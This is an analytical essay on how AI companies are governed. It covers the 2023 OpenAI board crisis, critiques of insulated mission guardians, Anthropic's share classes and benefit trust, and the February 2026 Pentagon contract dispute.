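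Shear contradicted the safety explanation on 20 November, writing that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, reached a similar conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also criticized the directors for hurrying, for not making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and for not foreseeing that the company would become unstable.

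OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the deal that ended the crisis. On the central point, though, it is consistent with the accounts of the directors who dismissed Altman. Toner testified that there was no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty with the directors and his reluctance to let them oversee him. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said the directors had real doubts about whether they could believe him. Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman in writing of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Toner and McCauley had made similar accusations in *The Economist* in May 2024, writing that senior leaders had privately told the board of "a toxic culture of lying".

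Some of the alleged lies were about safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). She also complained more broadly that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticized the way the directors had removed him. The court dismissed Musk's case without deciding whose account was right.

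These accounts conflict less than they seem. Directors who have to judge whether a powerful system is safe rely on what the chief executive tells them about it. If he misleads them, they can't do that job, even if they have never disagreed with him about a particular model. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made much the same argument at the trial. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion depended on the facts he was asked to assume. But his argument explains how a dispute about honesty could also be a dispute about the mission, which the directors never managed to explain to their employees that November.

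### Fried and Reiter's argument about guardians

Fried and Reiter use the episode to argue against mission guardians in general. Founders might install them because they believe that a company should serve society, and that independent guardians will make it do so but directors chosen by investors won't.

But nobody can make the guardians do it well. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but not to how much the manager benefits humanity. Voters and shareholders also can't dismiss guardians who choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "agents without principals".

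Critics usually conclude that guardians will do too little. The company needs investors, business partners, founders and staff, all of whom want it to make money, and a guardian gains nothing personally by resisting them. Fried and Reiter accept this, but add that the same lack of accountability can lead guardians to do too much. A guardian who loses nothing if the company collapses may take a stand that an owner would avoid. Fried and Reiter don't count harm to investors alone as failure, because guardians exist to put the mission ahead of profit. The arrangement has clearly failed when guardians hurt investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

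Fried and Reiter find double trouble at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the two companies in their sample whose investors could not remove the guardians. The third, Anthropic, gave its investors a kill switch. Fried and Reiter conclude that investors should be wary of fully insulated guardians, and that regulators shouldn't expect many companies to adopt them voluntarily. They doubt that either meltdown would have happened under ordinary directors answerable to people with money at risk.

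#### How good a precedent is Ben & Jerry's?

The guardians at Ben & Jerry's had much narrower powers than OpenAI's directors. They held nine of the 11 board seats, and only a majority of the nine could request the removal of one of them. But Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations, leaving the board responsible for the brand's integrity, social mission and charitable giving. Fried and Reiter argue that ending ice cream sales in Israeli-controlled territory fell outside even this mission, which had covered issues like sustainability and farming and was supposed to be nonpartisan.

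It is hard to say how much the guardians cost Unilever. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion in market value very soon after the July 2021 announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results that month and warned about rising commodity costs. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but many other things happened to Unilever in that period. She reports that the states that divested held almost $1 billion of its stock. That is less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion, and a pension fund that sells shares doesn't take money out of the company. Reuters linked the chief executive's departure to a failed attempt to buy part of the drugmaker GSK and to the arrival of an activist investor.

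Other costs are clearer. Unilever settled the directors' lawsuit by agreeing to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and later to spend $2 million a year for at least a decade on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides were back in court by 2024. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum.

Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit, which disqualified the chair and two other guardians. The rest resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct. Fried and Reiter's argument suggests an owner couldn't do this. They answer that the guardians are contesting it in court, and that for more than four years everyone had behaved as though nobody could remove them.

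The guardians' successes are also harder to see than their failures. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. That episode led to no boycott or lawsuit, so it gets only a paragraph in a history with many pages on Israel.

#### Did OpenAI suffer double trouble?

Fried and Reiter write that the board harmed "or at least endangered" OpenAI's investors. "Endangered" is the right word, because the investors came close to losing everything but didn't. The company was valued at $80 billion in a share sale that closed three months after the crisis, up from $29 billion the year before, and at $852 billion by May 2026.

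The damage to the mission is more plausible. Altman stayed, while most of the directors and several prominent safety-minded researchers left. Fried thinks the directors made OpenAI less safe, though he told Gioino that he wasn't accusing them of bad character or even of a wrong decision. It's hard to know what would have happened if they hadn't fired Altman. Sutskever might have left anyway, since he had long wanted Altman gone. Ordinary directors, chosen by investors, would probably have kept a chief executive who was making those investors rich, whether or not he was honest about safety. That would have prevented the meltdown but not fixed the problem that led to it.

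With only three companies in the sample, the choice of companies matters a lot. Fried and Reiter leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk, which have outside investors and are controlled by a trust and a foundation, because in those cases the mission and the investors' interests mostly coincide. This is reasonable if the subject is severe conflict, but readers can't infer from the sample how control by a mission body works in general. Studies of foundation-owned companies, which are common in several European countries, have found them relatively profitable.

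Fried's involvement is another reason for caution, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The arbitration in which he served as an expert witness is confidential, and he doesn't identify the dispute or the side that hired him. He and Reiter also thank Summers, one of the two directors who joined OpenAI's board in the settlement, for comments.

### Employees who own part of the company

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), the chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Developments in the Law* that covers the crisis, explains the board's defeat differently. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who in 2017 described how public companies lose their social commitments. A bidder might offer shareholders a high price for a clean company, intending to make it more profitable by polluting. A shareholder who cares about pollution may still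 sell, because she doesn't feel responsible for an outcome that her few shares won't decide. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and start polluting before a bidder appears.

OpenAI had no public shareholders, but its employees and a supplier owned a share of its future profits and could destroy the company by leaving. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". An employee on a fixed salary usually wants a stable employer, since she gains little if a gamble pays off and may lose her job if it doesn't. Paying her in equity reverses this preference. OpenAI and Anthropic had protected their boards from shareholders, who posed little threat, but had given the same financial motive to employees and suppliers, who had far more leverage.

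OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money that weekend. Investors had been planning to buy their shares, but after the dismissal some were pulling out or considering valuing the shares at zero. When the sale went through, at an $80 billion valuation, the shares were worth about 2.8 times as much as in the previous sale. (The chapter calls this an increase of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.) Microsoft had leverage because OpenAI depended on its servers. Altman had said earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to them.

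Microsoft's promise of a job to everyone at OpenAI also made the threat to quit believable. An employee who quits alone gives up her unsold shares, and the company survives. If nine-tenths of her colleagues quit, the shares are worth little whether she stays or goes, so it makes sense to leave with them. Each new signature therefore made the next one safer. Someone could sign purely to keep the company together, without any opinion on whether Altman had lied.

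Money isn't the only explanation for the letter, and the claims about motives are speculative by the chapter's own account. The employees had received no real explanation for the dismissal and were on their third chief executive in three days. Sutskever also fits the theory poorly, because he set the dismissal in motion despite owning a stake that would be worth about $7 billion by the trial. He testified that he changed sides because the company would otherwise have been destroyed, which both an owner and a believer in the mission could fear.

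In 2017 Musk told his co-founders that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they doubted it would restrain whoever controlled an AGI company. Six years later, employees successfully used that power against the board on behalf of the chief executive. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson compare the employees' action to a union without the union, and warn that it could encourage employees elsewhere to defy their boards. Whether staff restrain a leader or protect him depends on what they want, which a leader can influence to some extent by giving them valuable shares.

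### Was the check at fault, or this board?

In his essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that nonprofit boards tend to perform badly because of how they are set up, even when their members are capable. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. He wrote that a nonprofit's directors have great power, since they can dismiss the chief executive, but usually have other jobs and spend a few hours a month or less on the organization. It's rarely clear which tasks are theirs and which belong to the staff. Nobody holds them accountable for doing badly, because there are no shareholders or voters to replace them. A director can easily go years without doing much, and then face an enormous decision with little practice.

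This fits OpenAI quite well. The board learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, so it was poorly informed even on the largest matters. *Amoral Drift* suggests that the directors were too far from daily work to sense how employees and Microsoft would react. WilmerHale's finding that they didn't expect to destabilize the company supports this. These weaknesses are reasons to give a board more time, its own staff and direct contact with employees below the chief executive, rather than to leave the chief executive unsupervised.

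The board's formal power was about as strong as it could be, since the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone. But in practice their power depended on whether employees would work for his replacement and whether Microsoft would keep supplying the computers. The directors seem to have prepared for the legal decision and neglected these practical conditions. Ben & Jerry's directors made a similar mistake when they tried to stop sales that Unilever was able to guarantee by other means.

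One theory is that the board lost because it lacked a convincing public explanation. Sutskever and Murati are evidence that a better explanation alone might not have been enough. They knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, since Sutskever had written it down and Murati had discussed his removal at length, yet both signed the letter. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly to restore order (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026, in Chinese). The same article reports Toner's view that Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realizing that she would decide the outcome.

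If Toner is right, the board's worst mistake was to appoint Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would support the dismissal. With her firm support, and a promise from Microsoft to keep working with whoever led OpenAI, employees would have had less reason to think that the company would collapse. Some would still have left because of the share sale or out of loyalty to Altman. Nobody can say how many, but if most had left, the board would have failed however competently it acted.

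Preparing better would also have meant telling more people. The directors kept their circle small because they thought Altman would defeat them if he had warning, and the speed with which he rallied employees and investors afterwards suggests their fear was reasonable. But the secrecy left them without allies. They could have reduced this problem by starting earlier and asking for less, which would not have forced 770 people to choose between their chief executive and their board over a weekend. For example, they could have hired outside lawyers to examine Sutskever's evidence, insisted on direct reports from the safety staff, or filled the three empty board seats.

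Nothing in the public record explains why the board had to dismiss Altman that Friday. Sutskever had been collecting evidence for a year, and no one has described a dangerous model that was about to be released. The four directors decided in secret, acted within hours and asked for nobody's consent. Advocates of executive discretion want a chief executive to be able to act the same way, so the directors' failure is also a warning about that way of deciding. An objection from Microsoft or a frank conversation with Murati might have stopped them, or at least shown them what they still had to arrange before calling Altman.

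## Anthropic's trust and its founders' majority of votes

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 without anyone else's approval, and nobody could dismiss them. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, divides those powers. When its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a trust had the right to elect most of the directors, while seven co-founders controlled most of the ordinary shareholder votes, so who is in charge depends on the decision being made.

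### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which registered the company's shares for sale, sets out five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share each. In the table, a "general vote" is one open to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
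|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | General votes, with 49.9% between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | General votes, with 50.1% | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of seven directors | No |
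| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The voting power of the founders' share doesn't depend on how much of the company they own, unlike that of the ten-vote shares at SpaceX and Meta. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owned about 240 million Class A shares when Anthropic filed, or roughly a tenth of the company between them. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, which would leave them with about 2% together. If they held ten-vote shares and everyone else had one vote per share, that 2% would give them around 17% of the votes. At Anthropic they would still have 50.1%, and issuing new Class A shares would not reduce that share of the votes.

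Shareholders can also keep the votes on shares they give away. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the contracts filed with the S-1. The proxies let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote the shares of two charitable shareholders.

Some of the largest outside investors have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% after the listing, and that both hold Class N shares. These shares generally turn into voting Class A stock only when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer.

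### How the seven founders decide

The founders' company has seven members: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to cast the 50.1%, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, isn't a member.

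Amodei is in a weaker position than Musk at SpaceX. Even with his sister's support, he needs two more founders to win a general vote.

If most of the founders can't agree on a proposal, their 50.1% of the votes follows the split among Class A shareholders. For example, if Class A holders support the proposal by 60 to 40, the founders' votes also divide 60 to 40, and it passes with 60% of the total. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to the Class A shareholders, though the founders' own Class A shares count in that vote. This gives the seven founders a good reason to settle their differences in private, and makes them the kind of small, united group that Hamilton distrusted.

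The founders' share has no fixed end date. It ends once fewer than three of the seven have been members of their company for 90 days. If the voting rule stayed the same as founders left, power would be most concentrated just before that point, when two of the three remaining members could direct 50.1% of the votes.

Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and the founders' share would not decide the result. The trust would keep electing the other four because its share doesn't expire. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until that point and the trust to run it afterwards.

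### The trust and its four directors

The trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Zinner reports that trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit.

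The trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was empty in the months before the listing, so it had elected only three of the six sitting directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held each seat on 7 October. Holders of common stock had elected the Amodeis, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

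With six directors in office, the trust's three could in effect be outvoted, because the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, though only if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The trust therefore went about five months without a majority of the sitting directors, although it had a majority of the seats. The trustees could have fixed this by electing another director.

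The trust's majority after the listing depends on an additional approval, which Zinner notes is needed to elect one of its four directors. If that approval were refused and the seat stayed empty, the trust would again have three directors out of six.

### Dismissing the chief executive

Under the ordinary Delaware rule, the board appoints and removes officers, and four of the seven directors are enough to do so. If the trust's four directors came to believe, as OpenAI's directors did, that the chief executive was misleading them, they could dismiss Amodei without anyone else's vote.

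The trustees couldn't order the directors to replace the chief executive, because directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgment. But the trustees can generally remove a director they elected and choose another. If a majority of trustees is enough to do this, as it is for appointing new trustees, three of the four current trustees could change the board and wait for the new directors to replace the chief executive.

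The founders' 50.1% of the votes would not directly prevent Amodei's removal as chief executive, because they have no vote on the directors the trust appoints. But the founders could keep him on the board in one of the three seats they control. OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive and director on the same day, whereas Anthropic's might have to find a successor willing to work under a board that still included Amodei and his sister.

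In October, even the first step would have failed if the other directors had supported Amodei. His conflict of interest would have kept him from breaking the tie, but a motion fails on a three-to-three vote. The trust would have needed Razavi's vote or a quick appointment to the empty seat.

The people who defeated OpenAI's board had no votes on it. Anthropic's employees own stock, so they would have the same reason to resist a dismissal that threatened its value. Its suppliers have more complicated interests. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes as payment for chip rent, at 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. Some of Google's financing depends on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the published contract. A supplier that distrusted the new chief executive could make the change expensive just by enforcing its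 contract.

Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft decisively helped Altman in 2023 by offering jobs to his staff, not by using a contractual right. The trust's directors would have to get several suppliers and a majority of the employees to cooperate before acting, and would probably have to keep Amodei from finding out.

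### Blocking a model release

Amodei can stop a release on his own authority. He can also delay other work, as he did in November 2026 with the training of Anthropic's next large model. A majority of the board could also order him to hold a model back, since the board has the final say over the company's management. Nobody else has a comparably direct way to stop a release.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies the trustees authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. They can advise the company and elect directors who take their advice seriously. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a particular release itself.

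Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important company decisions. The two descriptions are compatible if the important decisions are structural ones. For example, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock has required its consent. The report is not evidence that the trust has a veto over models.

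The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Offering a model to customers on Anthropic's own servers is different from handing it to another company, so this notice wouldn't necessarily cover an ordinary launch. Notice also helps only if the trustees can act in time. They would have to persuade four directors, or replace some and persuade the replacements, while engineers finished preparing the product.

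A board vote on a release in October would have shown the problem with the empty seat more clearly than a vote on Amodei's job. If the trust's three directors had voted to stop a launch and the other three had voted for it, Amodei would have had no obvious conflict of interest under the charter, so he could have broken the tie in favor of his own decision.

Such a disagreement may not reach the directors, given the missing mandate that the law scholar Kevin Frazier described to Stokel-Walker. Directors can still ask to review a release, but they have to know there is something to ask about. The gap matters most for internal deployment, where no public announcement would alert them.

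The founders' majority has little effect on a launch. Shareholders don't normally vote on products, and the three directors they elect are a minority of the board. If the trust's directors blocked a release, the founders could not use their 50.1% to reverse the board's vote. They could try to weaken the trust, or tell the staff that outsiders were putting the company at risk.

### Removing the trustees

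The other trustees can remove a single trustee fairly easily, presumably by declining to reappoint him when his one-year term ends. It is much harder to remove all the trustees against their will or to take away the trust's right to elect directors, and who can do either has been the most disputed question about the design.

Anthropic intended from the start that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could override the trustees. Fried and Reiter contrast this kill switch with the insulated boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. The trust's original design also let the company, and groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust's terms, so they might have gone to court to restrain the trustees instead of trying to abolish their powers.

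In the version of Anthropic's charter that loops examined, converting the trust's share into common stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. He concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Nineteen days later, according to Rijo, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its S-1 as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2.

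Before the listing, removing the trust reportedly required the support of 85% of shareholders. The listing changed who has the votes, so that figure is no longer a safe guide to who could remove it. If the rule still required 85% of the general vote, the founders could block removal, because all other shareholders together would have only 49.9%. To remove the trust, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A holders, or about 70% of all Class A votes, some of which are their own. Amazon and Google would have no say, though their consent would matter a great deal if every share counted equally.

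Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that a different coalition, the founders with the employees' support, can overrule the trust. That fits with the new Class E stock, which Anthropic gives to employees other than the co-founders and which carries votes only on limited matters. Employees who join a competitor lose this stock.

If he is right, neither the founders nor the employees alone can overrule the trustees, and each group can block the other's attempt. Public shareholders can't overrule them over the founders' objection. The 85% test would then matter less than whether the staff would side with the founders or with four trustees whom most of them have probably never met. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board, which suggests that Anthropic's would side with the founders, though a vote gives people more time to think than a letter their colleagues are already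 signing.

### Protection from investors, and protection from trustees

The best argument for Anthropic's design is that it protects the company's leaders from short-term financial pressure while keeping them accountable. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote, which rules out the kind of takeover that leads to what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift.

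This could help Amodei decide to delay a model. A chief executive who expects investors to replace him after two bad quarters may release a product he has doubts about. Amodei doesn't have to fear being replaced by investors, although he may still care about the share price because he and his employees own stock.

The same votes also protect him when he wants to move too fast, because investors worried about lawsuits or a public disaster can't outvote him and his allies. Protection from investors only helps safety if the leaders are more cautious than the investors. Anthropic says it believes the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and some of them have worked on AI safety for years. But the arrangement will outlast their current views, which is much the same reason Sutskever and Brockman objected to Musk's plan in 2017.

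The trust is supposed to supply the missing restraint because its trustees, unlike the founders, the investors and most of the staff, have no stock to protect. In the original version, the trustees watched the managers, and shareholders could remove the trustees in an extreme case. This power was supposed to answer Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who do too much.

If Mowshowitz is correct, the listing shifted the power to overrule the trustees to the founders and employees, whom the trustees are supposed to oversee. Requiring both groups to agree makes the power harder to abuse. But the arrangement still leaves investors with much less of the role that made Anthropic the exception in Fried and Reiter's comparison, and it gives the trustees a reason to avoid a confrontation that would unite the founders and employees.

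Anthropic's critics also object to how the trustees were selected. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who chose their successors, so the founders shaped the body that supervises them. This objection gets weaker as the membership changes. Of the four trustees in office at the listing, only Shah was among the original five. Gradual turnover doesn't guarantee independence, because people tend to appoint others they know and respect, but it is very different from a chief executive choosing his own overseers.

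The secrecy was harder to defend. Anthropic presented the trust as a public safeguard from 2023 but kept the agreement private for about three years. During that time, an employee who relied on the trust when deciding to join, or a government official who cited it, could not check when shareholders were allowed to abolish it. Anthropic published the agreement in October 2026 because it wanted to sell shares to the public. loops had asked for publication for a different reason, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable models.

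The three examples give only limited support to another complaint, that every additional consent slows the company down. Amodei can stop or launch a model without asking the trustees, and an ordinary board vote needs no approval from the founders' company. The delays arise when somebody wants to change the people in charge. A new director may need an extra approval, and overruling the trust requires agreement between groups that could easily disagree. Those delays could be serious in an emergency in which the chief executive was the problem, but they do little to hinder an executive who wants to act quickly.

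### Whether the trust is powerless

Well before the listing, critics argued that the trust might be powerless because shareholders could remove it under terms that nobody outside the company could inspect. Publishing the terms answers that part of the complaint. Critics also objected that the trustees have never visibly used their power against the company. This is harder to assess, because the threat of removal can change how a chief executive behaves even if nobody carries it out.

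The trustees' board appointments are the clearest evidence of what they do. Narasimhan, whom they elected in April 2026, runs a large company in a heavily regulated industry, and Hastings and Liddell have decades of experience in business. These are plausible choices for a board that supervises a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but none of the three is known for work on the dangers of AI.

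Anthropic's S-1 describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office cover the last three fields well, but none became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it called the trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company anticipate effects on workers and economies, which is closer to an adviser's job.

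The trustees advised Anthropic on Claude Mythos, a model the company restricted access to because of its hacking ability, and Anthropic gave them the closing commentary in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). But their advice isn't a binding check, even if the company follows it most of the time.

The strongest public evidence against the trustees is that they left a board seat empty for five months. They may have had good reasons, since suitable directors are hard to find and many candidates would have conflicts of interest. But filling the seat mattered more than any comment they could have written, because it decided whether their directors could outvote Amodei's side of the board, and it was one of the few important things they could do on their own initiative.

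The trustees can replace a majority of the directors, so "powerless" is too strong a word for them. If all four seats were filled by directors who agreed with them, they could probably have the chief executive replaced within weeks, provided the staff and suppliers tolerated it. They could not reliably stop a model from launching the next day. The trust is therefore a better safeguard against a leader who has shown bad judgment for months than against a single catastrophic decision, especially one he could make before the trustees heard about it.

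The listing will make even the slower power harder to use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on the structure. Public shareholders can sell their shares, even though they can't remove the trustees over the founders' objection. A fight over the chief executive would now affect the share price within minutes, and every employee with stock could see what the trustees' decision had cost.

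## Speed and the Pentagon's deadline of February 2026

According to the argument from speed, a company should leave urgent decisions to one person. Anthropic's trustees would need weeks to replace a chief executive, but in February 2026 the US Defense Department gave Dario Amodei three days to accept terms he had been resisting for months. He refused. That same week, Sam Altman negotiated an agreement between OpenAI and the department, then revised it three days after announcing it.

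### What the department demanded

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024. In a March 2026 order (*Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*), a federal court found that the Pentagon apparently did not object at first to Anthropic's usage policy, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

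That fall the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of every version of Claude. Anthropic agreed to all but the same two uses. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The department's objection to the exceptions was partly about speed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an official's account of a conversation about using Claude to help shoot down a missile, when the military might have only minutes to decide. According to the official, Amodei answered that the department could call Anthropic and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to missile defense. In court, Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, claimed more narrowly that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders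 had told the department to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits.

### The four days

On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth told Amodei to accept the department's terms by 5 p.m. on Friday, or he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Congress created that label for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and no administration had applied it to an American company. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

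Amodei refused on Thursday. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He said Anthropic would help the department switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

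Frenkel, Metz and Barnes interviewed a dozen people with knowledge of the negotiations for *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*. By their account, the two sides disagreed over only a few words on Friday afternoon. The department wanted to analyze commercial data on Americans, and Anthropic wanted a legally binding promise that the department would not use Claude for this. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, but was told that Amodei was meeting with his executive team and needed more time.

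At 3:47 p.m. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some of them six months to phase it out. At 5:14 Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Critics of executive discretion have a similar worry about chief executives, but Hegseth wanted fewer limits on his own department.

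Amodei would probably have refused even if he had left his meeting to answer sooner. The few words still to be agreed concerned the practice he had condemned the day before, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the department's latest language had made "virtually no progress". Trump had also told Hegseth that morning that the post was ready, and he published it more than an hour before the deadline. Michael already had a framework agreed with OpenAI.

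### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

Altman first discussed a deal with Michael on Wednesday 25 February, and they had a rough framework within a day. They settled the details by phone at about 10 p.m. on Friday, and Altman announced the agreement that night.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, quotes the main terms. The department could use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control, or for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI said the contract held the department to the laws and policies in force at the time, even if they later changed. The models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters and with cleared employees involved, which gave OpenAI some practical control after delivery. Anthropic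 testified, and the department did not dispute, that it could not alter or shut down Claude once the model was running on the military's isolated systems.

OpenAI said its agreement had better safeguards than Anthropic's original contract. A US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise Anthropic rejected.

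On Monday 2 March OpenAI announced new language prohibiting deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," Altman wrote in a post quoted by SFist (2026), adding that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

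The new clause resembles the promise Anthropic had failed to get on Friday, but it is narrower. It covers only deliberate or intentional surveillance, whereas Anthropic had wanted to keep Claude away from the commercial data altogether. Still, the department was willing to negotiate over purchased data three days after breaking with Anthropic on the subject. It may have become more flexible after losing a supplier, or Michael may have preferred dealing with Altman, as people told Frenkel and colleagues.

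### What speed bought, and what haste cost

By moving quickly, OpenAI got into classified work, where Anthropic had been ahead of every competitor. But OpenAI probably could have waited another week, because the department had given itself six months to replace Claude and wasn't about to lose access to AI. Michael later told Fortune (2026) that he wanted several companies on identical terms because, he said, "I need redundancy". Altman said he had hurried to calm the dispute, and OpenAI asked the government to offer every lab the same terms. Hegseth still formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

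OpenAI lost some goodwill and a senior executive because of its haste. Users started a "delete ChatGPT" campaign, according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and consumer hardware, resigned on 7 March. She called her objection "a governance concern first and foremost", The Next Web (2026) reports, and wrote that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI could repair the contract only because the department agreed to change it.

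Amodei published Anthropic's refusal within two days of the ultimatum, but he had held the position since the fall and had little left to work out. He acted more hastily on Friday night, when he wrote an internal post within hours of the announcements. After it leaked, he apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

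The sanctions hurt Anthropic much more than the post did. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled. This harm came from refusing, and a month of deliberation before the same refusal might not have reduced it.

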